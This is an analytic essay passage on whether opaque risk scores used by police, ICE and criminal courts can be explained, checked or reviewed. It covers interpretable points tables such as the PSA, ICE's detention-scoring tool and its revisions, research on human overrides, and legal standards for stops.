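Suppose ICE detains a man after a language model marks a tip about him as urgent. A court could compare the original tip with the model's summary. An expert could also replace his name with others and run each version hundreds of times, because the model's output may vary even when the text is the same. If the model marked the tip as urgent far more often with his name than with the others, that would be good evidence that the name affected the rating, whatever explanation the model produced. The expert would need the same version of the model and the same instructions that ICE used.

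Reading the activations would require more access. If the model is proprietary, the company that owns it would have to run the analysis or give the expert access to the activations. Even then, the description of the information found might be wrong, and the model might not have used that information.

A court could therefore get useful, partial evidence about the model, but not a verified account of why the model marked this particular tip as urgent. The court should not treat the model's own explanation as a verified account.

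## Replacing the black box with a model short enough to read

A court would not need an expert to interpret a model's activations if the agency had chosen a model that a judge could read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that public bodies should choose readable models for decisions such as bail and parole. She reasons that explanations of a black box are always wrong somewhere, and that short models predict about as well as long ones on the kind of data that criminal courts hold. If both claims are true, a black box with an explanation has drawbacks and no benefit.

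### Rudin's case against explaining

Many post-hoc explanations are simple models that imitate a complicated one. If the imitation were perfect, the agency could use the simple model instead. If the agency still needs the original, the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether their own case is one of them. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

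An imitation that predicts a model's scores well may still rely on different signals than the model does. The news organization ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a formula can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS calculates without it. Her objection concerns how COMPAS works, not whether its scores are fair to Black defendants.

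This premise is too strong for some of the methods covered earlier. A counterfactual can be exactly true, because the software checks it by rerunning the model, and a SHAP attribution can be exactly true for a plain weighted sum. These explanations fail by leaving things out, like the notice that listed ten of the traveler's 120 signals. But incompleteness is enough for Rudin's argument, since a short account of a long model has to be either inexact or incomplete.

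Rudin limits her premise about accuracy to structured data, meaning tables whose columns record something clear, such as age or number of arrests. She finds that on such data, neural networks and random forests seldom do much better than simple models. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by using the results to find and correct mistakes in the data, which is easier with a model people can follow.

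Her theoretical explanation is that the data rarely determine a single best model. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends partly on chance, so many different models predict it about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a short one. But equally accurate models can also give the same person different results, a problem known as predictive multiplicity. Picking the shortest model doesn't remove this problem, because a defendant it rates as high risk might have been rated low risk by another model that was just as good.

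Finding a short model takes more computation than fitting a long one. The software looks for the model with the lowest value of:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, which is the amount of accuracy worth giving up for a shorter model. If λ is 0.01, each additional rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. A program called CORELS used this approach on defendants from Broward County, Florida, and produced the following list:

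1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. It is also easy to challenge. The first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. A defense lawyer would quickly notice that, but a secret score could depend just as much on sex without anyone in court knowing.

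### A right to a glass box

Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) turn this idea into a legal rule for criminal cases. Courts would presume that any AI the government uses must be a "glass box", which judges, lawyers and jurors can fully understand, and the government would need strong evidence to justify an exception. Garrett and Rudin don't claim that courts should use AI.

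One of their reasons is that criminal justice data contain many mistakes, since police officers and clerks have priorities other than keeping good data. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 9% for a form with nine entries. People can also correct a mistake more easily if they can see which entries count.

In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (March 2026), law professor Brandon Garrett restates the argument in terms of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes someone's life, liberty or property. He argues that people are entitled to meaningful notice and a chance to respond, and that a black box "offers no notice". In his view, governments do not have to choose between an expensive proprietary system and no technology, because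 they can use tested, interpretable models.

The article describes interpretable systems as ones that set out the factors and weights behind their predictions. That definition is too loose for models that combine many weak signals, because Burrell's spam filter would meet it just by having all its weights visible. Garrett and Rudin's requirement that people can fully understand the model is a better test, and in practice it limits the model's length.

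### One defendant, scored by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use when deciding on release before trial, is short enough to read. It uses nine signals to produce separate scores for missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the PSA's developers chose the signals by analyzing court records from about 300 jurisdictions, and left out race, ethnicity and geography.

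Imagine a 22-year-old man under arrest for stealing a bicycle. He is already awaiting trial on another charge, has one misdemeanor conviction, and missed a court date last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes all the points needed to score him:

| Signal | His record | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
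| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Older missed court dates | None | 0 | – | – |
| Past sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
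| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Final result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No violence flag** |

A dash means the signal doesn't count toward that outcome. The PSA has one more item, which doesn't apply to him. It adds a point toward the violence flag for people aged 20 or younger whose current charge is violent.

His lawyer can now test the score without an expert. If the court dismissed the pending charge last week but the database still lists it, correcting the record lowers his new-arrest total from 7 to 4 and his new-arrest score from 5 to 3. His score for missing court stays at 4, because that total only falls from 4 to 3 and both totals convert to a score of 4. If he had been 23, his new-arrest score would have been 4 instead of 5. He can work out the effect of any such change himself, so the agency doesn't choose which ones he sees.

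The table also lets readers see choices worth disputing, without having to reverse-engineer the model. A pending charge adds three points to the new-arrest total and a felony conviction adds only one, although a pending charge is an unproven accusation. The developers can answer that a pending charge predicts new arrests better than a felony conviction does. The lawyer can reply that a prediction of arrest partly measures whom the police tend to arrest.

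Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires courts to show the defendant's result for each signal. It forbids them from calculating real scores by hand, to avoid human error. That seems reasonable as long as the parties can check the sum. It also advises courts never to list detention among the responses to a score, because the score is meant to guide the conditions of release.

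A judge who can see how a score was added up still can't tell from "5 out of 6" how likely a new arrest is. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) recommends that tools state how much risk there is and of what, because mock jurors who see a label such as "high risk" greatly overestimate the probability it represents. In Fulton County, Georgia, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research found that each extra point on the new-arrest scale was associated with 51% higher odds of a new arrest. Someone who scores 5 would therefore have about five times the odds of someone who scores 1, but the judge also needs the base rate to turn this into a probability.

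Rudin reproduces another points table that includes this conversion. It has five lines about age and past arrests, and predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. A score of 0 means a 27% chance, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73%. Each point adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, so the arithmetic is the same as in the smuggling case, but with only a few large weights.

### Two signals against 137

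The best-known evidence that short models are accurate enough comes from *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018). A model with two signals, a defendant's age and number of past convictions, predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which the paper describes as having 137 features. In the same study, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

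COMPAS starts with 137 questions. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives examples, such as whether the defendant's parents have ever been in jail. But equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the answers are used to assess a person's needs, such as treatment. Equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their two-signal model on the same data, which would make the model look better than it is.

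If the company is right that COMPAS uses six inputs, the comparison is much less dramatic. It is also poor evidence about opacity of scale, because COMPAS would not be a very long model. Rudin, like Rost, considers COMPAS secret rather than complicated. The company's reply makes that secrecy harder to defend, because a defendant such as Eric Loomis, who challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, could have checked six inputs.

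Garrett and Rudin cite more direct evidence, including a recidivism study in which interpretable models were as accurate as the most powerful machine learning methods for many purposes. They also cite work in which short models outperformed both COMPAS and the PSA, so a readable table like the PSA is not necessarily the best short model available.

The Fragile Families Challenge compared a short model with much longer ones. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child, such as the child's school grades or whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Their best models did only slightly better than a benchmark model with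 four variables. They explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes.

This could mean that most of what decides these outcomes is missing from the data, or that the models failed to learn what was there. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, which draws on interviews with 40 of the families, distinguishes the first problem, irreducible error, from the second, learning error. Irreducible error comes from the task itself, so no model can remove it. Learning error also depends on how researchers build the model, so better methods or more cases might reduce it. The study had three times as many variables as families, so learning error could have been large. A longer model trained on millions of families might have beaten the benchmark by more.

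### What longer models add

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) contains a strong example for defenders of complex tools. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a large collection of decision trees on records of more than half a million arrests in New York City, using signals such as the current charge and criminal history. They estimated that if judges had followed the model's predictions, the city could have jailed the same number of people and cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates.

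These are estimates from past records, and nobody knows how the people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who had similar cases. If the estimates are even roughly right, refusing to use such a model would keep many people in jail for no good reason. But the main comparison is between the model and the judges. It shows that statistical prediction can improve on the judges' decisions, but not how much of that improvement a points table could have achieved. Rudin would expect a short model to perform almost as well on structured data like these.

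If a readable model is even one percentage point less accurate, a city with 100,000 cases a year would misclassify 1,000 more people. Some of them would sit in jail needlessly, and others would go free and hurt someone. Rudin's stronger rule avoids this dilemma because it applies only when the models perform equally well, so whether it applies would depend largely on how a court measures performance.

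In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues show how the choice of measure can hide a difference. They repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment with 645 participants and got nearly the same result on the original data. People who were told after each answer whether it was right were 64% accurate, and COMPAS was 65% accurate. They then tried datasets in which fewer people reoffended. For violent crime, where the base rate was 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and participants without feedback were right 60% of the time, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would also score 89%.

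In two of the datasets, Lin and colleagues could add ten signals, such as employment and substance use, to the five in their statistical model. Its yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, because few people had a risk above 50% with either set of signals and the best answer was almost always "no". But the longer model was better at ranking people by risk, which is what an agency needs when it has room in a supervision program for only some of them. In one dataset, the half of the group that the longer model ranked as riskiest contained 80% of those who later went back to prison, compared with 58% for the half that participants ranked as riskiest using the same 15 signals.

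This is good evidence against relying on two signals for everything, but weaker evidence for a black box, because a weighted sum of 15 signals still fits on one page. CORELS and COMPAS may likewise look equal in yes-or-no accuracy even if one ranks people better, so anyone who applies Rudin's rule should also compare rankings.

### When the evidence is spread thin

The case for long models is strongest for sparse behavioral data, which cover thousands of small actions, with each person having taken only a small share of them. In *Predictive Modeling with Big Data* (2013), Junqué de Fortuny, Martens and Provost studied nine applications of such data, from book reviews to bank transactions. Accuracy kept improving as they trained on more people, even at very large scale, partly because rare actions become informative only once enough people have taken them. Moeyersoms and colleagues found that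 compressing such data into fewer signals often made predictions worse.

A short list of Likes does badly on the Facebook data. The average Like appeared in only 0.3% of files, so a model with ten such Likes would have information on about 3% of users and would give everyone else the same score. More popular pages would cover more people, but each would reveal less about them.

The arguments on both sides hold, but for different kinds of data. "Number of past arrests" already sums up many events that clerks have recorded over the years, so a model that uses it can be short. Nobody has done this summing for raw license plate records. HART mostly used the first kind of data, criminal records, so Rudin would want a police force to justify its millions of decision points. The traveler with 120 separate weak signals is an example of the second kind, because no ten-line table could have flagged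 him.

Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are the best method for images, sound and large bodies of text, but they describe one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with examples from its training, as accurately as an ordinary network. A birdwatcher can check whether the photograph really shows the red cap that the network matched. It is less clear that this would work for a language model that sorts tips, because the evidence has no parts a person can compare side by side.

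An agency with sparse data can still try to create meaningful columns. The Border Patrol could replace its raw plate records with a few counts, such as return trips to the border within a day, and build a points table from them. The table would probably miss some smugglers whom a larger model would catch. Rudin's weaker proposal would show how many, because it would require the agency to build the table and report its accuracy before anyone accepted that the black box was necessary.

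### A readable rule can still be arbitrary

A short model can still be a bad one. In March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. A Department of Justice memo told officers to use a points sheet to decide who was a member. Aspen Public Radio's *Advocates say flawed 'checklist' targets Venezuelans for deportation under archaic wartime act* (2025) reports that the sheet lists 20 observations worth between two and ten points each. Officers classify anyone with at least eight points as a member, and can do the same for someone with six or seven after consulting a supervisor and a government lawyer.

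Eight points are easy to reach. ASISTA's *Alien Enemies Act Alert* (2025), written for immigration lawyers, lists six points for calling or texting a known member, two for appearing in a group photograph with members, and two for living with one. A man who texts a cousin who is a known member about a wedding, then appears in the photographs with him and his friends, has eight points, or ten if the cousins share a flat. The sheet then counts one family relationship three times, just as a classifier can count one arrest four times, but anyone who reads the sheet can see the repetition.

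Tattoos are worth four points on the sheet, according to The Independent. In log-odds, a signal should have a positive weight only if it is more common among members than among other people. Federal and Texas authorities have linked the gang to tattoos of crowns, stars, trains and the Air Jordan logo. Ronna Rísquez, a journalist who has written extensively about the gang, told NPR that these designs are fashionable among young Venezuelans and don't identify members. If crowns are equally common in both groups, their correct weight is zero, yet a crown tattoo adds half the points needed to deport someone.

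The White House defended the process by saying that officials use "a litany of criteria". But more criteria do not help if each is weak evidence and several measure the same thing. The PSA's developers could check their points against court records that show who missed a hearing or was arrested again. Officials would need reliable records of who was and was not a gang member to do the same, and the sheet can't provide those.

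Lawyers could make these objections because the rule was short. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) submitted the sheet to a federal court. According to Law&Crime, its motion cited experts who say the gang has never used tattoos or hand gestures to show membership. If the government had used a neural network trained on photographs and phone records, the lawyers would first have had to find out whether tattoos affected the result.

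The sheet became public on March 28, about two weeks after the government had flown 137 men to a prison in El Salvador under the Act. In December 2025, Chief Judge James Boasberg ruled that the men had been denied due process and ordered the government to facilitate a hearing, according to Michigan Public (2025). The government said it would appeal. The ruling was based on the missing hearing, not on the quality of the points. To dispute a text message or a tattoo before the plane left, each man would have needed the sheet and his own score.

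## Whether human review makes up for opacity

Agencies that use opaque scores often argue that an official makes the final decision, as the Department of Homeland Security does when it classifies ELITE. If the official really decides, the score's opacity matters less, because a detained man can ask the official for reasons, but an official who approves whatever the software recommends has no reasons of their own to give.

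For human review to make up for opacity, the reviewing official needs information about the person that did not come from the score and enough time to consider it. They also need real authority to disagree with the score and some way to tell when it is wrong.

Human review raises the share of flags that are correct only if reviewers cancel false flags at a higher rate than correct ones. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 cars, of which 300 carry contraband. A supervisor who cancels 200 flags at random will cancel about 60 correct ones and 140 false ones, so 30% of the remaining flags will be correct, the same as before. A supervisor with good independent information might cancel half of the false flags and only a tenth of the correct ones. That would leave 270 correct flags and 350 false ones, so 44% would be correct. To judge its reviewers, an agency therefore has to find out whether they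 cancel the right flags, not just how often they cancel them.

### How ICE scored the people it arrested

The best-documented example is the Risk Classification Assessment, which ICE introduced nationwide by January 2013 to recommend whom to detain while their deportation cases were pending. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstruct its rules from records they obtained by suing the government. ICE officers had to run it on almost every adult they took into custody, which meant at least 350,000 people a year. It worked as follows:

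1. The officer recorded any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or a serious illness.
2. The program checked whether the law required detention, for example because of certain criminal convictions.
3. It added up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records.
4. It added up points for flight risk, mostly from an interview. Family ties and a stable address lowered the total.
5. It rated each risk as low, medium or high, and looked up the combination in a table.

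The table gave one of four recommendations: release the person, detain them but allow release on bond (a sum of money they forfeit if they don't return), detain them without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. A supervisor made the final decision in every case.

Consider a man who crossed the border without permission in 2005. Police arrest him for driving without a license, and he has a conviction for the same offense from three years ago. He has a lawyer, and lives with his American-born son at an address he has had for years. ICE changed the rules several times, and his recommendation would have changed with them:

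| Rules from | Danger points | Flight points | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 (medium) | −10 (low) | Supervisor decides |
| February 2015 | 0 (low) | −3 (low) | Release |

The man and his record are the same in every row. In 2014, ICE lowered the highest total that counted as low danger from 4 to 3, and in 2015 it stopped counting minor traffic offenses.

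The 2015 rules also gave 14 flight points to anyone who had entered without permission after January 1, 2014, while community ties could subtract at most six. The date came from the Obama administration's list of priorities for deportation. Evans and Koulish object that being a priority doesn't make someone likely to flee. When a supervisor saw "high flight risk" on the screen, that rating might have been based almost entirely on the person's date of arrival.

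The program was opaque because ICE kept its scoring tables secret, not because of its scale. It drew on hundreds of factors but applied written rules and simple sums, so a lawyer with the tables could have checked a client's score by hand, as with the Public Safety Assessment. When Evans, Koulish and their colleagues requested the tables in 2014, the department replied that it had no such records, and it agreed to release them only in a January 2017 settlement. ICE also did not show the results to the detainee, the detainee's lawyer or the immigration judge who reviewed the detention.

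The records appear to show a serious programming error. The program treated violating a protection order as an offense that requires detention, although Congress had not listed it as one. Evans and Koulish think this may have led ICE to deny bond to thousands of people. Supervisors had reviewed these cases, but a supervisor who trusted the program to apply the law correctly would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

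### What the supervisors added

Supervisors did have some independent information. ICE told them to consider facts that the program left out, such as whether the person had arrived as a child or might qualify for a visa as a crime victim. They had to click a link to see a reminder of these factors. The main screen showed the person's name, age, citizenship, case status, risk levels and recommendation. Supervisors could open the details behind the risk levels but didn't have to. If they disagreed with the recommendation, they had to write an explanation, so agreeing was less work.

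They also had limited time. ICE makes its first custody decision within 48 hours, according to *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020). With 350,000 people a year, ICE's 24 field offices each had to make an average of about 40 such decisions a day.

Even so, supervisors overrode the program in 25% of cases in its first months. The figures that ICE compiled in February 2013 show the direction:

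| | Program's recommendation | Supervisors' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain, with bond possible | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor decides | 20% | – |

Even if supervisors had denied bond in every case the program left to them, bond would have been denied in only 67% of cases. They must have overridden a milder recommendation in at least another 9%.

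Some of these overrides were probably correct. The most common reason was that the person faced expedited removal, a fast form of deportation for which the law requires detention, and the program had wrongly offered bond. The next most common was drunk driving. Some field offices automatically detained anyone arrested for it, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. Supervisors who followed such a policy overrode the program without assessing the individual.

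In *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, Koulish examined 592 cases from the Baltimore office in spring 2013. The program recommended release in only 0.8% of them, or about five. Supervisors overrode most of these recommendations but accepted most recommendations to detain. When the program left the decision to them, they chose detention 57% of the time.

### Changing the score to match the officials

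ICE could have checked whether supervisors were improving on the program by tracking the people it released and counting how many missed a hearing or committed a crime. Evans and Koulish found no sign in the records that it had adjusted the scoring based on such results. Instead, ICE changed the scoring in January 2014 to bring it closer to what supervisors were already deciding, predicting in a memo "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the recommendations.

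The change worked as intended. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* describes a government review that found overrides fell from nearly 22% in the first year to 7.6%. When an agency edits a score until officials agree with it, their agreement is no longer evidence that the score is right, so the drop in overrides doesn't show that the program became more accurate.

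Officers also disagreed with the program more often when it rated someone as low danger than when it rated them as high. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analyzed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Under an early version of the program, officers objected in 33% of low-danger cases and 18% of high-danger cases. Under the version in use by 2016, they objected in 20% and 2%. Officers may have known things that the program missed about people it rated as low danger, but if they were only correcting random errors, they should also have found a fair number of people whose danger it overstated.

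Politics also seems to have affected the officers. On Monday, September 26, 2016, the union that represents ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump for president. Over the surrounding six weeks, officers objected in an average of 26% of low-danger cases. They objected in 43.5% on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1% on the Wednesday, though the program had not changed. This evidence is suggestive, because the mix of cases could vary from day to day and the effect was brief, but it is hard to think of a reason why people arrested that week would have been so much more dangerous than the program rated them.

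A larger change followed Trump's inauguration. Koulish and Evans (2021) report in *Punishing with Impunity* that supervisors' overrides for people rated as low danger rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. In June, ICE removed "release" from the possible recommendations, and overrides dropped quickly. According to Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*, the department said it made the change to align the program with a presidential order on immigration enforcement. That policy reason is unrelated to whether any particular person is likely to flee.

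### The removal of "release"

Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018) reports that an ICE spokesman pointed out that staff could still override the program. The removal of "release" as a recommendation is a good test of that defense. If supervisors had been judging each person independently, changing the recommendation for the same kind of person should have made little difference to the outcome.

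*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions from just before and just after the change on June 5, 2017. People whom ICE arrested around the same time should be similar on average, so a sudden shift in decisions on that date is probably due to the software. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

Before the change, officers overrode "release" recommendations well over half the time and almost never overrode "detain" recommendations. Afterward, the program recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. When officers did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. An officer who reviewed a case carefully and found a good reason for release was therefore less likely to change the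 outcome.

Hausman cannot say how much of the fall came from removing the "release" recommendation, because ICE also changed the flight-risk scores and made the program refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. Officials may have trusted the software or taken the update as an instruction from their managers. Hausman does not choose between these explanations, but he suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence might have given the recommendations extra weight. He adds that changed recommendations have also had large effects on criminal bail, which independent judges set. Either way, nobody was checking the recommendation, so the reason makes little difference to the detainee.

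In New York, the ICE office departed from the program's recommendation less than 1% of the time after 2017, according to a lawsuit that The Intercept describes. When detainees reached an immigration judge, often after weeks or months, judges granted bond to about 40% of them. These are the plaintiffs' figures, and a judge who disagreed with ICE was not necessarily right. But unlike the ICE reviewers, the judges did not work for ICE, had not seen the program's recommendation, and could hear evidence from the detainee.

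Chugh (2022) argues that a risk tool could improve due process in immigration cases if it were properly calibrated and used. Chugh would rebuild the tool around the factors that clearly affect whether people return to court, and would involve immigration judges. ICE never tried this approach, so the history of its program doesn't refute the argument. A tool with published rules, tested against court attendance, could give a detainee strong evidence against an officer who wanted to detain him anyway.

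### Judges who set the score aside

Such a tool would help only if officials paid attention to it. Judges in criminal courts often don't, which is the opposite of the problem at ICE. Hausman cites research in which judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. He also notes a common finding that judges set a high bond or deny bond for people with low risk scores, particularly when the defendant is Black.

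A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, and to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without payment unless the judge gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that about 90% of defendants would have gone home immediately without paying if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29% did. The law changed how judges set bail at first, but they gradually returned to their old habits. The number of people released rose only a little, and missed court dates and new arrests also increased slightly.

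The New York estimates by Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that judges could jail far fewer people without any increase in missed court dates. Every judge who ignores a sound low risk score gives up part of that benefit. Requiring a written reason for each override doesn't seem to prevent this, since Kentucky's judges could satisfy the requirement with a few words.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment more directly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the defendant's scores, so any difference in decisions between the two groups must come from the scores or luck. They found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterward. They also found weak evidence that the scores led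 to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Automatically following the recommendations would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's, so the judge was not necessarily wrong to set them aside. The algorithm seemed better than the judges in New York but worse than the judge in Dane County, so an agency can't assume either result without testing its own tool on its own cases.

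### Whether explanations make better reviewers

Explanations might help officials recognize which scores to reject. The husky experiment gives some evidence for this, since far fewer students trusted the bad classifier once they saw that it relied on snow. But those students were judging a whole model with an obvious fault, while a supervisor usually has to judge a single score from a model that is often right.

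*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, describes experiments closer to the supervisor's task. About 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two signals or eight. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw the weight it gave each signal.

People who saw the weights of the two-signal model were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at deciding when to follow it. The researchers also included odd apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. Participants who could see the weights were worse at correcting these mistakes than those who saw only the prediction. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartments were.

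This casts some doubt on the idea that a readable model is enough. A defense lawyer can use a short points table to check a score, having both a reason to look for errors and knowledge of the client. A tired official with the same table may just find the score more convincing. The participants were volunteers guessing prices, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a custody suite.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern when they combined results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and adding explanations made no clear difference. Combinations tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own, perhaps because they could then tell when to ignore it. An agency that adopts a model because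 it outperforms its officers should therefore be cautious about claiming that those officers will catch the model's errors.

### An arrest nobody checked

Sometimes a reviewer can catch an error without any explanation of the software. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes how officers arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting at home in Tennessee. A facial recognition program had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on December 24.

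The police did not know how the program had picked her out. Knowing would have taught them something about the geometry of faces, but not where she was on the day of the fraud. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time, and Vagle notes that an ordinary investigation before the arrest would easily have found it.

The program's manufacturer said that trained officers must independently corroborate a match. It is unclear how much corroboration took place. The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including reliance on AI tools used by a partner agency, and changed their AI policy. When one agency runs the search and another acts on it, each can assume that the other checked the match. Requiring officers to record their independent evidence before they ask for a warrant would reveal a lack of corroboration in cases like this one.

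## Whether a score can justify a stop or a detention

Police who record their evidence before they act still need enough of it to satisfy the law. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, but must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" and not just a hunch. An arrest or a full search usually requires the higher standard of probable cause. The Court has repeatedly declined to put a number on either standard. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), it held that reasonable suspicion takes considerably less than a preponderance of the evidence, so a stop can be lawful even if the officer's suspicion is more likely to be wrong than right.

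### Adding up innocent facts

None of the facts has to be suspicious by itself. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), federal drug agents had stopped Andrew Sokolow at the Honolulu airport. *Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) lists the five things they knew. Sokolow had spent more than 20 hours flying for a visit of about 48 hours to Miami. He had paid for his ticket from a wad of twenty-dollar bills and had checked no luggage. He also seemed nervous and appeared to be using a false name.

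An appeals court ruled the stop unlawful. Under its test, facts like these counted only if there was also evidence of ongoing crime and the government could document that the combination did not fit significant numbers of innocent people. The US Supreme Court rejected that test and upheld the stop, so the agents did not need to know how many innocent travelers matched the same description.

Sokolow was carrying cocaine. *Reasonable Suspicion and the Fourth Amendment* (1989) contrasts him with Andrea Hankins, a vacationer whom customs agents strip-searched the same year. She was not a drug courier, and the only grounds for suspicion seem to have been that she was Black and had only carry-on luggage. Judges see many more cases like Sokolow's than like hers, because defendants ask a court to exclude evidence only when a search has found some. Judges therefore can't easily learn from their own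 cases how often a given kind of suspicion is wrong.

The Court went further in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), in which a Border Patrol agent had stopped a driver on an unpaved road in a remote area. A lower court had given no weight to any observation that had an innocent explanation. The justices unanimously rejected this as a "divide-and-conquer analysis" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2002). The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, still applies the rule, which lets agents consider the area, the distance to the border, the time of day and the usual traffic. A highway classifier could easily use the same signals.

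Each of the 120 signals against the traveler in the smuggling case has an innocent explanation, but together they are strong evidence if they are independent. This supports the Court's reasoning in *Arvizu*, so a judge who accepts that decision can't reject a classifier just because it combines individually innocent facts.

When a classifier combines thousands of signals, nobody can examine the combination. Sokolow involved only five facts, so a judge could think about how they relate. For example, someone who stays for two days seldom needs to check a bag, so the short visit and the lack of checked luggage are partly the same fact. At the hearing, Justice John Paul Stevens asked about a traveler who made the same trip on Super Bowl weekend, and the government's lawyer agreed that an obvious explanation would make a difference. With a large classifier, an officer could read out every signal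 and still be unable to say why they add up to suspicion, or how an innocent explanation would change the score.

### A flag that is right less than 1% of the time

A court should ask how often a classifier's flags are right before asking whether anyone can explain them. Suppose an agency screens 10 million drivers, of whom 1 in 10,000 is carrying contraband. Its classifier flags 90% of those drivers and 1% of the others.

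| | Carrying contraband | Not carrying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| All drivers | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged driver is carrying contraband is 900/100,890, or about 0.9%. The agency could still advertise the classifier as 99% accurate, because it sorts 99% of all drivers correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate.

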